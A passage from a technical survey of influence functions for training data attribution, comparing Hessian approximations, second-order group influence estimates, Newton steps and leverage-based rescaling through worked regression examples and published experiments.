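The individual shares are probably noisy. When a single hidden layer is widened from 16 to 32 units, the share due to ignoring cross-layer links rises from 9% to 47%, then falls to 25% at 64 units and rises to 43% at 128. The overall order is more convincing because it recurs across settings, but it may not carry over to convolutional networks or transformers, which Hong and colleagues didn't test. They also ignored every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value instead of using damping, and didn't check how this threshold affected the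 results.

### Flat directions in larger networks

Ignoring flat directions can make influence estimates less accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* restricted the estimates for MLPs on MNIST and FashionMNIST to directions above various curvature thresholds. LDS fell considerably when only the steeper directions were kept. LiSSA converged first in the steep directions, but LDS kept rising as the flatter directions converged.

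Their method, ASTRA, speeds up this slow part by combining the two approaches. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and then applies LiSSA-type updates, multiplying each one by the damped EK-FAC inverse:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α(G_EK + λ̃I)⁻¹[(G̃ₖ + λI)xₖ − v].

ASTRA multiplies each update by the inverse of G_EK + λ̃I, where G_EK is EK-FAC's approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix and λ̃ is the damping. This lengthens the steps in flat directions and shortens them in steep ones. Errors in EK-FAC affect how quickly the updates converge but not the answer they converge to. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. The same step size worked for it on all four tasks in the comparison, while LiSSA's best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1.

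ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, including GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The gain was largest for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaging ASTRA's estimates over several trained models gave an LDS of 0.6, versus 0.25 for EK-FAC. Part of that gain comes from averaging. Convolutional layers are also hard to approximate with EK-FAC, which makes extra assumptions about how gradients at different image positions are related.

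A gain this large is compatible with the small solver error Bae and colleagues found, because they measured distances between outputs, and even a small error in the inverse can change the order of the predictions.

### When the identity matrix is good enough

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, report that the identity matrix can do better than LiSSA and EK-FAC. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on image datasets with real labeling errors, removed the 5% of training images that each method scored as most harmful, and retrained. The table shows average test accuracy over five datasets, three of which are versions of CIFAR-10 with different amounts of labeling error:

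| Method | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| No images removed | 80.90% |
| EK-FAC | 81.26% |
| LiSSA | 82.05% |
| Identity matrix | 82.27% |
| Identity matrix, averaged over five perturbed copies of the model | 82.93% |

The lead over LiSSA is small, and LiSSA did better than the single-model identity matrix on two of the five datasets. TracIn, which combines dot products from several checkpoints, reached 80.07%, which is worse than removing nothing.

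This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results because the two tests measure different things. LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples, since each random subset contains half of them. Yang and colleagues' test depends only on which images fall into the bottom 5%. Between 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong in the CIFAR-10 versions, so a method could fill its bottom 5% entirely with mislabeled images and still rank everything else badly. A mislabeled image often has a large gradient that points away from the test gradient, which a dot product can detect without curvature information.

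Another of their experiments suggests that more accurate influence estimates don't improve results on such tasks. They trained logistic regression models, for which the inverse Hessian exists and influence estimates usually work well. An attacker altered some of the test data, and they tried to make the models more robust by flipping the labels of the training examples with the most harmful scores. Average accuracy under attack rose from 70.77% to 78.38% with the identity matrix, 78.26% with EK-FAC and 76.02% with LiSSA. If more accurate estimates improved results, the identity matrix should have had no advantage here, unless LiSSA hadn't converged.

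On a small artificial dataset with 20 wrong labels out of 200, the gradient dot products from a three-layer MLP separated the mislabeled points from the others, while the influence scores mixed them together. Yang and colleagues attribute the influence scores' failure to errors in the inverse Hessian. They also warn that dot products can be unreliable for undertrained models, because their gradients are noisy. These results are good evidence for using the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian to clean data, but they don't show that doing so predicts leave-one-out effects.

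### Finding the sentences that taught a skill

Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences behind a skill, also compared how well three Hessian approximations found those sentences, for both facts and grammatical constructions. The three were the identity matrix, K-FAC and TrackStar. TrackStar estimates curvature by averaging the outer product of each compressed gradient with itself. It uses the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model, so its estimate can be far from the Gauss-Newton matrix G. In the five-point regression, the average squared gradient is 4, while G is 1.6.

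Each test item had a correct and an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much higher each sentence scored for the correct version than for the incorrect one.

In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar did best on facts with K-FAC close behind, and the identity matrix was consistently the weakest. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues made no clear difference, although it did in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues used a different test, and they also compressed the gradients and scaled them to the same length. Those two steps may hide the benefit of better eigenvalues.

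All three methods had trouble with facts. For a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at best 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the best result was 26%. With K-FAC, two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities.

This experiment tests whether the top-ranked sentences are relevant, not whether the influence estimates agree with leave-one-out retraining. The retrained models show that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain. If thousands of sentences contain the same construction, deleting any one of them may have almost no effect, even if it is a perfect example. Conversely, a sentence that mentions only Paris might make the model more likely to produce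 "Paris", so counting it as a miss could understate the accuracy of the influence estimate.

### Replacing the Hessian with sampled losses

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inverse Hessian by measuring losses on many slightly different versions of the trained model. If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together across these versions, the training example probably helps with the test example.

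More exactly, they sample weights θ near the trained weights θ̂ with probability proportional to

exp(−Σ βᵢL(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

where βᵢ is the weight of training example i, normally 1, and γ keeps the samples close to θ̂. The Bayesian influence of example i is the derivative of the average test loss f with respect to βᵢ. Differentiating the average gives

−Cov(L(zᵢ, θ), f(θ)).

This is the effect of adding weight, so the effect of removing it has the opposite sign. Computing the covariance requires only the losses at the sampled model weights. To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues continue training with small random batches, add noise at each step, and pull the model weights back toward θ̂.

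The method is closely related to the ordinary influence estimate. If the samples follow a bell curve around θ̂, its covariance matrix is (H_sum + γI)⁻¹, where H_sum is the Hessian of the summed training loss. The leading term of the Bayesian influence is then the damped influence estimate. With γ = 0, the next term is

−½ tr(H_f H_sum⁻¹ Hᵢ H_sum⁻¹),

where H_f and Hᵢ are the Hessians of the test loss and of example i's loss. Further terms involve higher derivatives, which is why Kreer and colleagues say that the method captures higher-order geometry.

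"Higher-order" here refers to the shape of the losses around θ̂. The Bayesian influence is still a first-order estimate in the removal weight. In the five-point regression with γ = 0, θ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/8. When (2, 4) is both the removed point and the test point, the ordinary estimate of the rise in test loss is 2, the Bayesian estimate is 2.125, and the true value is 6. The extra term barely reduces the linearization error, and it shrinks relative to the leading term as the dataset grows.

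For the retraining test, Kreer and colleagues retrained a ResNet-9 on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10 and repeated the whole experiment with five seeds. Bayesian influence and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, with Bayesian influence slightly higher on small datasets and slightly lower on large ones. Both scored higher than the identity matrix and TRAK.

Three details weaken this comparison. The scores varied a lot between seeds, although the methods' scores tended to move together. The EK-FAC damping was only 10⁻⁸, and too little damping can lower LDS considerably. The paper's formula for LDS also compares test images within each subset, whereas Park and colleagues compare subsets for each test image. If the experiment followed that formula, a method could score well by predicting which images are hard, and the values aren't comparable with those in other papers.

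Bayesian influence did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of a set of Wikipedia texts. The LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the identity matrix and 0.110 for Bayesian influence, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian influence score was the best from a wide search over sampling settings. They attribute the low score to the sampling, which is difficult in networks with many flat directions, and expect better samplers to close the gap. The small difference between EK-FAC and the identity matrix suggests that curvature information, at least in EK-FAC's form, adds little on this task.

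## Second-order terms in the removal weight

Even with an exact Hessian, the influence estimate is linear in the removal weight, and the response function can curve far from this linear estimate when a large group is removed from the training set. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu et al.) adds the second-order term in the removal weight, which makes the estimate quadratic.

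### Reweighting the group and the rest

Let U be a group of m training examples out of n, and let p = m/n be its share of the data. The ordinary estimate lowers the weight of the group and leaves the other examples alone. Basu and colleagues also raise the weight of the others, so that the total stays the same:

(1/n) [ (1 + ε) Σ_U L(z, θ) + (1 − εp/(1 − p)) Σ_rest L(z, θ) ].

They measure ε relative to an example's normal weight, so removal means ε = −1 instead of the ordinary −1/n. At ε = −1 the group has no weight and the expression is the average loss over the remaining data. The ordinary scheme gives the same θ, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. If training includes a separate weight-decay penalty, the two schemes give different θ, because the constant then changes the weight of the data loss relative to the penalty.

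To find the terms of the series, write the trained weights as θ̂ + εθ⁽¹⁾ + ε²θ⁽²⁾ + …, substitute this into the condition that the gradient is zero, and collect the terms with the same power of ε. Let g be the sum of the group's loss gradients at θ̂, and H_U the average of the group's Hessians. The terms in ε give

θ⁽¹⁾ = −H⁻¹g / ((1 − p)n),

which is the ordinary first-order term divided by 1 − p. The terms in ε² give

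Hθ⁽²⁾ + (p/(1 − p)) (H_U − H) θ⁽¹⁾ + ½T[θ⁽¹⁾, θ⁽¹⁾] = 0.

T is the array of third derivatives of the training loss, which measures how the curvature changes as the weights move. Basu and colleagues assume that the T term is small and drop it, which leaves

θ⁽²⁾ = (p/(1 − p)) (I − H⁻¹H_U) θ⁽¹⁾.

The correction depends on how the group's curvature differs from that of the full dataset. If the two are equal, removing the group doesn't change the average curvature, and θ⁽²⁾ is zero.

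In the five-point regression the loss is quadratic, so T really is zero. For the point (2, 4), p = 0.2, H = 1.6, g = −4 and H_U = 4. This gives

θ⁽¹⁾ = 4 / (0.8 · 5 · 1.6) = 0.625 and θ⁽²⁾ = 0.25 · (1 − 2.5) · 0.625 = −0.234.

### The signs at removal

At ε = −1 the first term changes sign and the second doesn't, so the estimated change in the weights is −θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾. For the point (2, 4), the successive estimates are:

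| Estimate | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence estimate | −0.5 |
| First order, total weight kept constant | −0.625 |
| Second order, total weight kept constant | −0.859 |
| Retraining | −1 |

The main theorem in the paper by Basu and colleagues gives the plain sum θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾ instead, which is the effect of doubling the group's weight (ε = +1), not of removing the group. Flipping the sign of this sum to estimate the removal effect gives −0.391 for the point (2, 4), which is worse than using no correction. The paper also describes θ⁽²⁾ as a second derivative, but the derivation treats it as the coefficient of ε², which is half the second derivative.

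The paper's later formula for the change in test loss has the right signs. It multiplies the test gradient by

(1/n) · (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)² · H⁻¹g + (1/n) · p/(1 − p)² · H⁻¹H_U H⁻¹g,

which equals −θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾. The first part is a sum over the group's members, like the ordinary estimate. The second part multiplies each member's Hessian by every member's gradient, so the effect of a group is no longer the sum of individual effects. When the group is half of the data, the first part vanishes and the estimate consists entirely of these products.

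### Group size and leverage

If the group's gradients point in similar directions, g grows in proportion to m, so θ⁽¹⁾ is roughly proportional to p. The second term multiplies θ⁽¹⁾ by p/(1 − p), so it scales as m²/n² for small groups and hardly matters for one ordinary example in a large dataset. When the group is half of the data, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the two terms can be of similar size.

An ordinary example here is one whose curvature is not far from the average. Deleting (2, 4) needs the correction because that point supplies half of the total curvature but is only a fifth of the data. In linear regression, statisticians call this share the point's leverage. The points at (1, 0) have a leverage of one eighth each. When one of them is deleted, the weight-preserving estimates of the change are +0.156 at first order and +0.142 at second order, and the true change is +0.143. The correction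 still helps, but the first-order error was already small.

A point can have high leverage in a dataset of any size if it alone determines some direction of the weights. The leverages in a linear regression without weight decay add up to the number of weights, so the average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The 1/n² scaling for single examples is therefore most trustworthy when there are far more examples than weights.

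### The missing third derivative

The term that Basu and colleagues drop contains θ⁽¹⁾ twice, so it scales with p², like the term they keep. Shrinking the group therefore doesn't make it negligible by comparison. Dropping it is justified only if the curvature changes little as the weights move.

The simplified θ⁽²⁾ can miss the entire second-order correction, as it does in a logistic regression with only an intercept. Suppose 80 of 100 examples are positive. The model predicts a probability of 0.8, and its intercept is the log-odds, ln 4 = 1.386. Removing 40 positive examples leaves 40 positive and 20 negative ones, so the intercept falls to ln 2 = 0.693, a change of −0.693. The weight-preserving first-order estimate is −0.833. Every example has the same curvature, 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, so H_U equals H and the simplified θ⁽²⁾ is zero. The full second-order correction is +0.208, all of it from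 the third derivative. Including it gives −0.625, which cuts the error by about half.

Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, keep this term. They start from any change in the weights of the training examples. Let Δg and ΔH be the resulting changes in the average gradient and average Hessian at θ̂. Their second-order estimate of the new weights is θ̂ + δ₁ + ½δ₂, where

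δ₁ = −H⁻¹Δg and δ₂ = −H⁻¹ ( T[δ₁, δ₁] + 2ΔH δ₁ ).

Differentiating again gives the third-order term, and so on. Each new term depends only on the earlier ones and on derivatives of the loss, and all use the same H⁻¹. For a model with D weights, the array T would have D³ entries, but the method needs only its products with known vectors, as with the Hessian.

Basu and colleagues say their terms differ slightly from those of Giordano and colleagues, partly because their weighting keeps the total constant. But the formula above accepts any weighting. With a weight of zero for the group and 1/(1 − p) for every other point, it gives exactly −θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾, apart from the third-derivative term.

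### Tests against retraining

Basu and colleagues compared the first-order and second-order estimates with the results of retraining, using Pearson correlation. For logistic regression on MNIST, they removed 500 groups of each size, repeated this 10 times, and looked mainly at a test image that the model had misclassified. The results depended on how they chose the groups:

- **Random groups.** Once a group exceeded 36% of the data, the second-order term almost always raised the correlation by more than 40%. At half of the data the gain was over 55%. For small groups it was marginal.
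- **Groups from a single class.** These had 100 to 3,500 images, at most about 6% of the data. The gain was at least 15% at every size.

These gains come from the second term alone, because the factor 1/(1 − p) is the same for every group of a given size and so can't affect the correlation. But a percentage gain doesn't show how good the final estimate is, because a 40% rise could take a correlation from 0.3 to 0.42 or from 0.65 to 0.91.

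The result for single-class groups fits the formula well. Images of one digit can supply most of the curvature in the directions that distinguish that digit from others, so H_U differs a lot from H even when the group is small. The large gain for random groups is more surprising, because a random half of the data should have nearly the same average curvature as all of it. The gain may come from the model having thousands of weights and many nearly flat directions. A few images may supply most of the curvature in such a direction, and the inverse Hessian magnifies any imbalance between the removed images and the rest.

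When Basu and colleagues removed 60% of the points from a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points with five features, the second-order estimates were close in size to the actual effects, while the first-order estimates were far off. On Iris, the second-order term again helped most when they removed more than a third of the data.

The second-order correction did not make the estimates reliable for a neural network. Basu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers and sigmoid activations on MNIST, added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian, and removed between 10% and 50% of the data. The first-order and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, though the second-order estimate was marginally better. This fits the later finding by Bae and colleagues that removing larger groups also widens the warm-start gap, which no series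 expansion can correct.

Basu and colleagues also used the second-order estimate to search for the most influential group of a given size. With the ordinary estimate, this only requires ranking the examples by their individual scores and taking the top ones. The second-order estimate includes products between examples, so the search becomes a quadratic optimization problem, which they solved approximately. For groups of 10% to 30% of a synthetic dataset, the search found groups with higher influence than the ranking did. However, they measured that influence with the same second-order estimate that the search maximized, so the result shows that the search works but not that removing these groups would change a retrained model more.

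In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the series to higher orders and find that it amounts to giving each example in the group its own weight. They cite this in support of AirRep, a text encoder that learns such weights from the results of many fine-tuning runs. AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26 on four instruction-tuning datasets, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. That comparison doesn't test the series, because AirRep learns its scores instead of computing the series terms.

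### Error bounds for higher orders

Giordano and colleagues ran no numerical experiments but prove how quickly the error shrinks. Let δ be an upper bound on how much the reweighting changes the average gradient and its derivatives. The series up to order k has an error of order δᵏ⁺¹ as δ goes to zero. If the derivatives are bounded across all examples, δ is proportional to 1/n for a single deletion, so the error is of order 1/n² for the ordinary influence estimate and 1/n³ with the second-order term. Under weaker assumptions about the data, the guaranteed rates for the worst single deletion are only 1/n and 1/n^1.5, respectively.

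The proof requires that:

- a solution exists for every weighting on the way from the full dataset to the reduced one;
- the loss has k + 2 continuous derivatives;
- the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number, throughout a region that contains all these solutions;
- the reweighting is small enough that the Hessian stays invertible along the way.

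In the regression, the last condition requires the change in average curvature to be smaller than the original average curvature. Lowering the weight of (2, 4) to zero without raising the others reduces the average curvature from 1.6 to 0.8. This change is half the original, so the condition holds.

These bounds are less useful for large groups or large models. If a group is always 30% of the data, δ doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so the error needn't shrink either. The constants also grow with the number of weights, D. Giordano and colleagues expect the bound on the third derivatives of the loss to be of order D^1.5, which is about 700,000 for a logistic regression on MNIST with 7,840 weights. They attribute this poor scaling to a loose step in the proof, so the actual errors may be smaller than the bounds suggest.

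The bounds also don't cover the simplified term of Basu and colleagues, which drops the third derivative. This leaves an error of order δ², the same order as the error of the ordinary influence estimate. The simplified term can still reduce the error a great deal, as it does for (2, 4), but the faster rate requires the third derivative.

A different kind of higher-order approximation leads to the same conclusion. In *Approximate Cross-validation*, Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020) expand the training loss without the deleted example in powers of the change in the weights, and minimize the resulting polynomial. A cubic polynomial can decrease without bound, so they add a penalty that keeps the solution near θ̂. An expansion to order q approximates the average leave-one-out loss with an error of order 1/n^q. The quadratic version is a Newton step, which needs no penalty and has an error of order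 1/n². Reducing the error to order 1/n³ requires a cubic expansion, and therefore third derivatives.

### When the series converges

Adding terms helps only if the series converges. For a quadratic loss, let μ be the share of the curvature in a given direction that comes from the removed group. In the ordinary series, which leaves the weights of the other examples unchanged, each term in that direction is μ times the previous one. μ is below 1 whenever the remaining data still determine the model's parameters, so the series converges, though slowly if μ is close to 1. With μ = 0.9, the first two terms recover only 19% of the true change.

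In the weight-preserving series the ratio is (μ − p)/(1 − p). For (2, 4) this is 0.375 instead of 0.5, because raising the weight of the other points replaces some of the lost curvature. But the ratio can fall below −1 if the group is more than half of the data and supplies a small enough share of the curvature. For example, the four points at (1, 0) are 80% of the data but supply half of the curvature, so the ratio for removing them is −1.5. Their removal leaves only (2, 4), and θ rises from 1 to 2.

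| Terms kept | Remove (2, 4), ordinary | Remove (2, 4), weight-preserving | Remove four points, ordinary | Remove four points, weight-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.625 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.859 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 3 | −0.875 | −0.947 | +0.875 | +4.375 |
| Retraining | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

In the last column the second-order term gives the wrong sign, and further terms make the estimate worse. The weight-preserving response function for this removal is

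θ(ε) = (1 − 4ε) / (1 − 1.5ε),

which is perfectly smooth from ε = 0 to ε = −1. The trouble lies on the other side, at ε = 2/3, where the denominator is zero. A power series converges only up to the distance of the nearest such singularity, whichever direction it lies in, and removal is further away than 2/3.

The singularity may not be at a real number. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) gives the example of log(1 + eˣ), which appears in the logistic loss. This function is smooth for every real x, but its Taylor series around zero diverges beyond a distance of π because 1 + eˣ is zero at the imaginary number iπ. Sao uses this to limit the step size of optimizers. The same theorem applies to a series in the removal weight, but the limit of π applies to a change in the model's output, so it doesn't translate directly into a maximum group size.

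When a series converges at a predictable rate, its later terms can be estimated instead of computed. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) derived the weight-preserving series for single deletions, including the third-derivative term, more than a decade before Basu and colleagues. It reports that for squared error, each later term is approximately the previous one times the deleted point's leverage h, so it divides the last computed term by 1 − h to account for the omitted terms. For (2, 4), with h = 0.5, this changes the second-order estimate from −0.859 to −0.625 − 0.234/0.5 = −1.094, which overshoots but is closer to −1. The approximation improves in larger datasets.

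### Why non-convex networks break the series

In a neural network, a group of examples can contribute more than the total curvature, which is impossible in a convex problem because no example has negative curvature. Suppose that in one direction the group contributes a curvature of 0.005 and the other examples contribute −0.004, for a total of 0.001. Then μ is 5, and each term of the ordinary series is five times as large as the one before. The total curvature reaches zero once the group has lost a fifth of its weight, and after that the loss curves downward. The minimum that the series approximated no longer exists, and retraining moves the parameters somewhere else. Even a small group can cause this if the total curvature is close to zero.

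The theory allows for such failures. Bae and colleagues derive the response function from the implicit function theorem, which guarantees a smooth function only in some neighborhood of the original weighting. Schioppa and colleagues prove their result without assuming convexity, but it is also local. Neither result gives the size of the neighborhood, and the weighting that fully removes a large group may lie outside it.

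Heo and colleagues argue that the response function of a non-convex model needn't be smooth in ε, and that this makes a second-order expansion poorly conditioned. In their 2026 retest, the correction by Basu and colleagues was unstable. In principle the objection also applies to the ordinary estimate, which uses the slope of the same function. But the second-order term is more vulnerable because it applies the inverse Hessian twice, so it can magnify an error in a nearly flat direction twice, unless the group's own Hessian is equally small in that direction.

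Including the group's curvature without a series avoids this problem. *Groups Don't Move as One*, published in October 2026, starts from the linearized PBRF and subtracts the removed group's share of the Gauss-Newton matrix from the objective. Damping keeps what remains positive definite, so a minimum always exists and convergence isn't an issue. In the five-point regression without damping, this gives the true change of −1. For larger models, the paper saves computation by sorting the group's members into clusters, computing an ordinary influence estimate for each cluster, and finding the best weighted sum of these estimates. With a single cluster, the method can only rescale the ordinary estimate of the weight change, but with several it can also change the estimate's direction.

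In tests on logistic regression, an MLP and a ResNet-9, this method predicted changes in test loss under the PBRF better than the ordinary group estimate did. This shows that accounting for the group's curvature reduces linearization error in networks as well, but the tests didn't compare the predictions with the results of retraining.

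## Newton steps and rescaled influence estimates

A Newton step estimate starts from the trained weights, as the influence estimate does, but uses the Hessian of the remaining data. It therefore accounts for the removed group's curvature without a series expansion in the removal weight.

### Using the Hessian of the remaining data

Sums are easier to work with here than averages. Let g be the sum of the removed examples' loss gradients at θ̂. Let H_sum be the Hessian of the summed loss on all the training data, and H_rem the Hessian of the summed loss on the remaining data. The gradient over all the data is zero at θ̂, so the gradient over the remaining data is −g. If the weights change by δ, the loss on the remaining data changes by approximately

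−gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_rem δ.

The δ that minimizes this expression is the Newton step estimate, which differs from the influence estimate only in the matrix:

Newton step estimate = H_rem⁻¹ g, influence estimate = H_sum⁻¹ g.

For linear regression with squared error, the quadratic expression for the loss is exact, so the Newton step gives the same result as retraining however many examples we remove. In the five-point regression, H_sum is 8. The point (2, 4) contributes 4 to that sum and has a gradient of −4. The influence estimate for removing it is −4/8 = −0.5, and the Newton step estimate is −4/(8 − 4) = −1, which is the true change.

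With one weight, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the removed point's leverage. For the point (2, 4), h is 0.5, so the influence estimate of −0.5 becomes −0.5/(1 − 0.5) = −1. For a point at (1, 0), h is 1/8, so the influence estimate of +0.125 becomes 0.125/(1 − 1/8) ≈ +0.143, which is the true value.

For other losses, the curvature changes as the weights move, and a single Newton step doesn't account for that. In the earlier intercept-only logistic regression with 80 positive and 20 negative examples, removing 40 of the positives changes the intercept by −0.693. At the original weights, each removed example has a gradient of −0.2 and every example has a curvature of 0.16, so the influence estimate is −8/16 = −0.5 and the Newton step estimate is −8/9.6 = −0.833. The Newton step is closer, but it overshoots because the curvature increases as the intercept decreases.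 A second Newton step, with the gradient and Hessian recomputed at the new weights, brings the total to −0.696.

According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, Pregibon noticed in 1981 that one Newton step gives a very accurate estimate of the effect of deleting a single data point in logistic regression. But each new group of deleted points needs its own inverse Hessian.

### Group removal in logistic regression

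The group-removal experiments by Koh and colleagues show how much of the influence estimate's error comes from using the wrong Hessian. Their five datasets ranged in size from 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish to 55,000 MNIST digits. The other three covered hospital readmissions, spam email and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. To make the influence estimates fail, Koh and colleagues chose groups that should change the model a lot, such as examples with similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test example. They also included random groups.

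As noted earlier, the estimates kept the right order but were usually too small. Groups whose removal lowers the test loss were the exception to this underestimation. For these groups, the errors in the weights and in the test loss partly cancel, as they did for the test point (1, 0) in the five-point regression.

Koh and colleagues split the error in influence estimates into the gap between the influence and Newton step estimates and the gap between the Newton step estimates and the results of retraining. On the four datasets where they computed Newton steps, the second gap was small, though larger for hospital readmissions than for the others. Most of the error therefore came from leaving the removed examples' curvature in the Hessian.

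Their theory doesn't explain why the rankings survived. For the total loss on the removed examples, they prove that, apart from higher-order terms, the Newton step estimate lies between the influence estimate and

1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²)

times that estimate, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and λ is the strength of weight decay. If σ is 100 times λ, the upper limit is 5,151 times the influence estimate, which allows almost any ranking.

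No such limit holds in general for predictions on a test example, and they constructed two kinds of failure. In one, they drew 120 training points from two overlapping clusters in 60 dimensions and picked the pairs of points for which the two estimates moved the weights in the most different directions. They could then find a test point for which the estimates were uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs.

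The other failure can occur even when each removed group consists of copies of a single point. For m identical points, each with leverage h, the Newton step estimate is the influence estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − mh). Suppose one set of copies supplies 90% of the curvature in its direction (mh = 0.9) and has an influence estimate of 1, while another supplies 10% (mh = 0.1) and has an estimate of 2. Their Newton step estimates are 10 and 2.2, which reverses their ranking.

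The estimated rankings also matched retraining reasonably well for groups that Koh and colleagues didn't construct themselves. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, they estimated the effect of removing each worker's examples from a logistic regression model. The Spearman correlation with retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. Workers wrote up to 35,000 examples each, but the number a worker wrote didn't predict the worker's estimated influence.

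### Rescaling each example by its leverage

A rescaled influence estimate adds up the Newton step estimates for removing each example on its own. It keeps part of the Newton step's correction but needs only one inverse Hessian.

In a linear model such as logistic regression, an example with features x has a gradient of the form r·x and a Hessian of the form c·xxᵀ. For logistic regression, c is ŷ(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability. The Hessian of one example thus has rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse after subtracting it:

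(H_sum − c xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H_sum⁻¹ + c H_sum⁻¹xxᵀH_sum⁻¹ / (1 − h), where h = c xᵀH_sum⁻¹x.

Here h is the general form of leverage. Multiplying both sides by r·x and collecting terms gives

Newton step estimate for one example = influence estimate / (1 − h).

Removing one example therefore changes the length of the estimated step but not its direction. The rescaled estimate for a group is the sum of these corrected steps, so it, like the influence estimate, is additive in the weights.

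The sum does not account for how removing one example raises the leverage of the others. When the four points at (1, 0) are removed from the five-point regression, the rescaled estimate multiplies the influence estimate by 1/(1 − 1/8) = 1.14, but the correct factor is 1/(1 − 4/8) = 2. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step when no example has a leverage near 1 and different examples overlap little in their gradients and curvature. Identical points overlap completely, and in the five-point regression the theorem covers only single deletions, for which the two estimates are equal.

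High-dimensional data suit the rescaled estimate better because random directions hardly overlap. For linear regression with Gaussian features and more examples than features, Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that it is close to the Newton step, relative to the size of the largest effects, if the number of removed examples k is well below n/√d, where d is the number of features. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, this limit is 1,000. The older guarantee they compare this with, which covers ordinary influence estimates, requires k to be at most about n/d², which is 1 in this example.

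### Rescaled estimates against retraining

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the estimates on two-class logistic regression, mostly using features from pretrained networks with fixed weights as inputs. They trained to the global optimum each time, so seed noise and the choice between warm-start and cold-start retraining did not affect the results.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features | Features per example |
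|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| CatDog | Cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| AutoTruck | Cars or trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| DogFish | Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Enron | Spam or other email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 |

If there were no weight decay and the Hessian were still invertible, the last column would be the average leverage. A leverage of 0.21 corresponds to a rescaling factor of 1.27, and a leverage of 0.80 to a factor of 5. Weight decay lowers the leverages, and in DogFish the Hessian is invertible only because of weight decay.

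On the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, with 40 groups for each way of choosing them. They compared estimated and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and the loss on the original training set. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the actual changes, about as close as the Newton steps, while the influence estimates were usually too small. The rescaled estimates were less accurate for ESC-50. They present these results as scatter plots without correlations or average errors, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare across datasets.

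Accuracy for larger groups is better than their theory suggests. For AutoTruck, n/√d is about 212, but 5% of the data is 480 examples. The theory leaves out constants, so this doesn't contradict it, but it suggests the rule is stricter than necessary for real data.

The advantage depended on the number of examples, as expected from the leverages. On the full IMDB dataset, the two estimates were similar. When Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on smaller random samples of the reviews, the influence estimates worsened much more than the rescaled ones. On DogFish, influence estimates became accurate only with strong weight decay.

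Leverage also suggests an answer to the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverages, rescaling multiplies all the influence estimates by about the same number, so the original estimates are too small but in the right order. In CatDog, the leverages evidently differed between groups, because some groups with larger influence estimates had smaller actual effects, and rescaling largely fixed the order. This explanation is convincing for groups of up to 5%, but Koh and colleagues removed up to 25%. Overlap between the removed examples matters more in larger groups, and individual leverages don't capture it.

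Rescaling also helps with single examples that have unusual features. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabeled test image to the AutoTruck training data and estimated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. Over repeated trials, influence estimates tended to understate the change, while rescaled estimates were much closer. Without rescaling, a search for harmful data could miss such an example because its leverage makes the influence estimate too small.

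### A second rescaling for random groups

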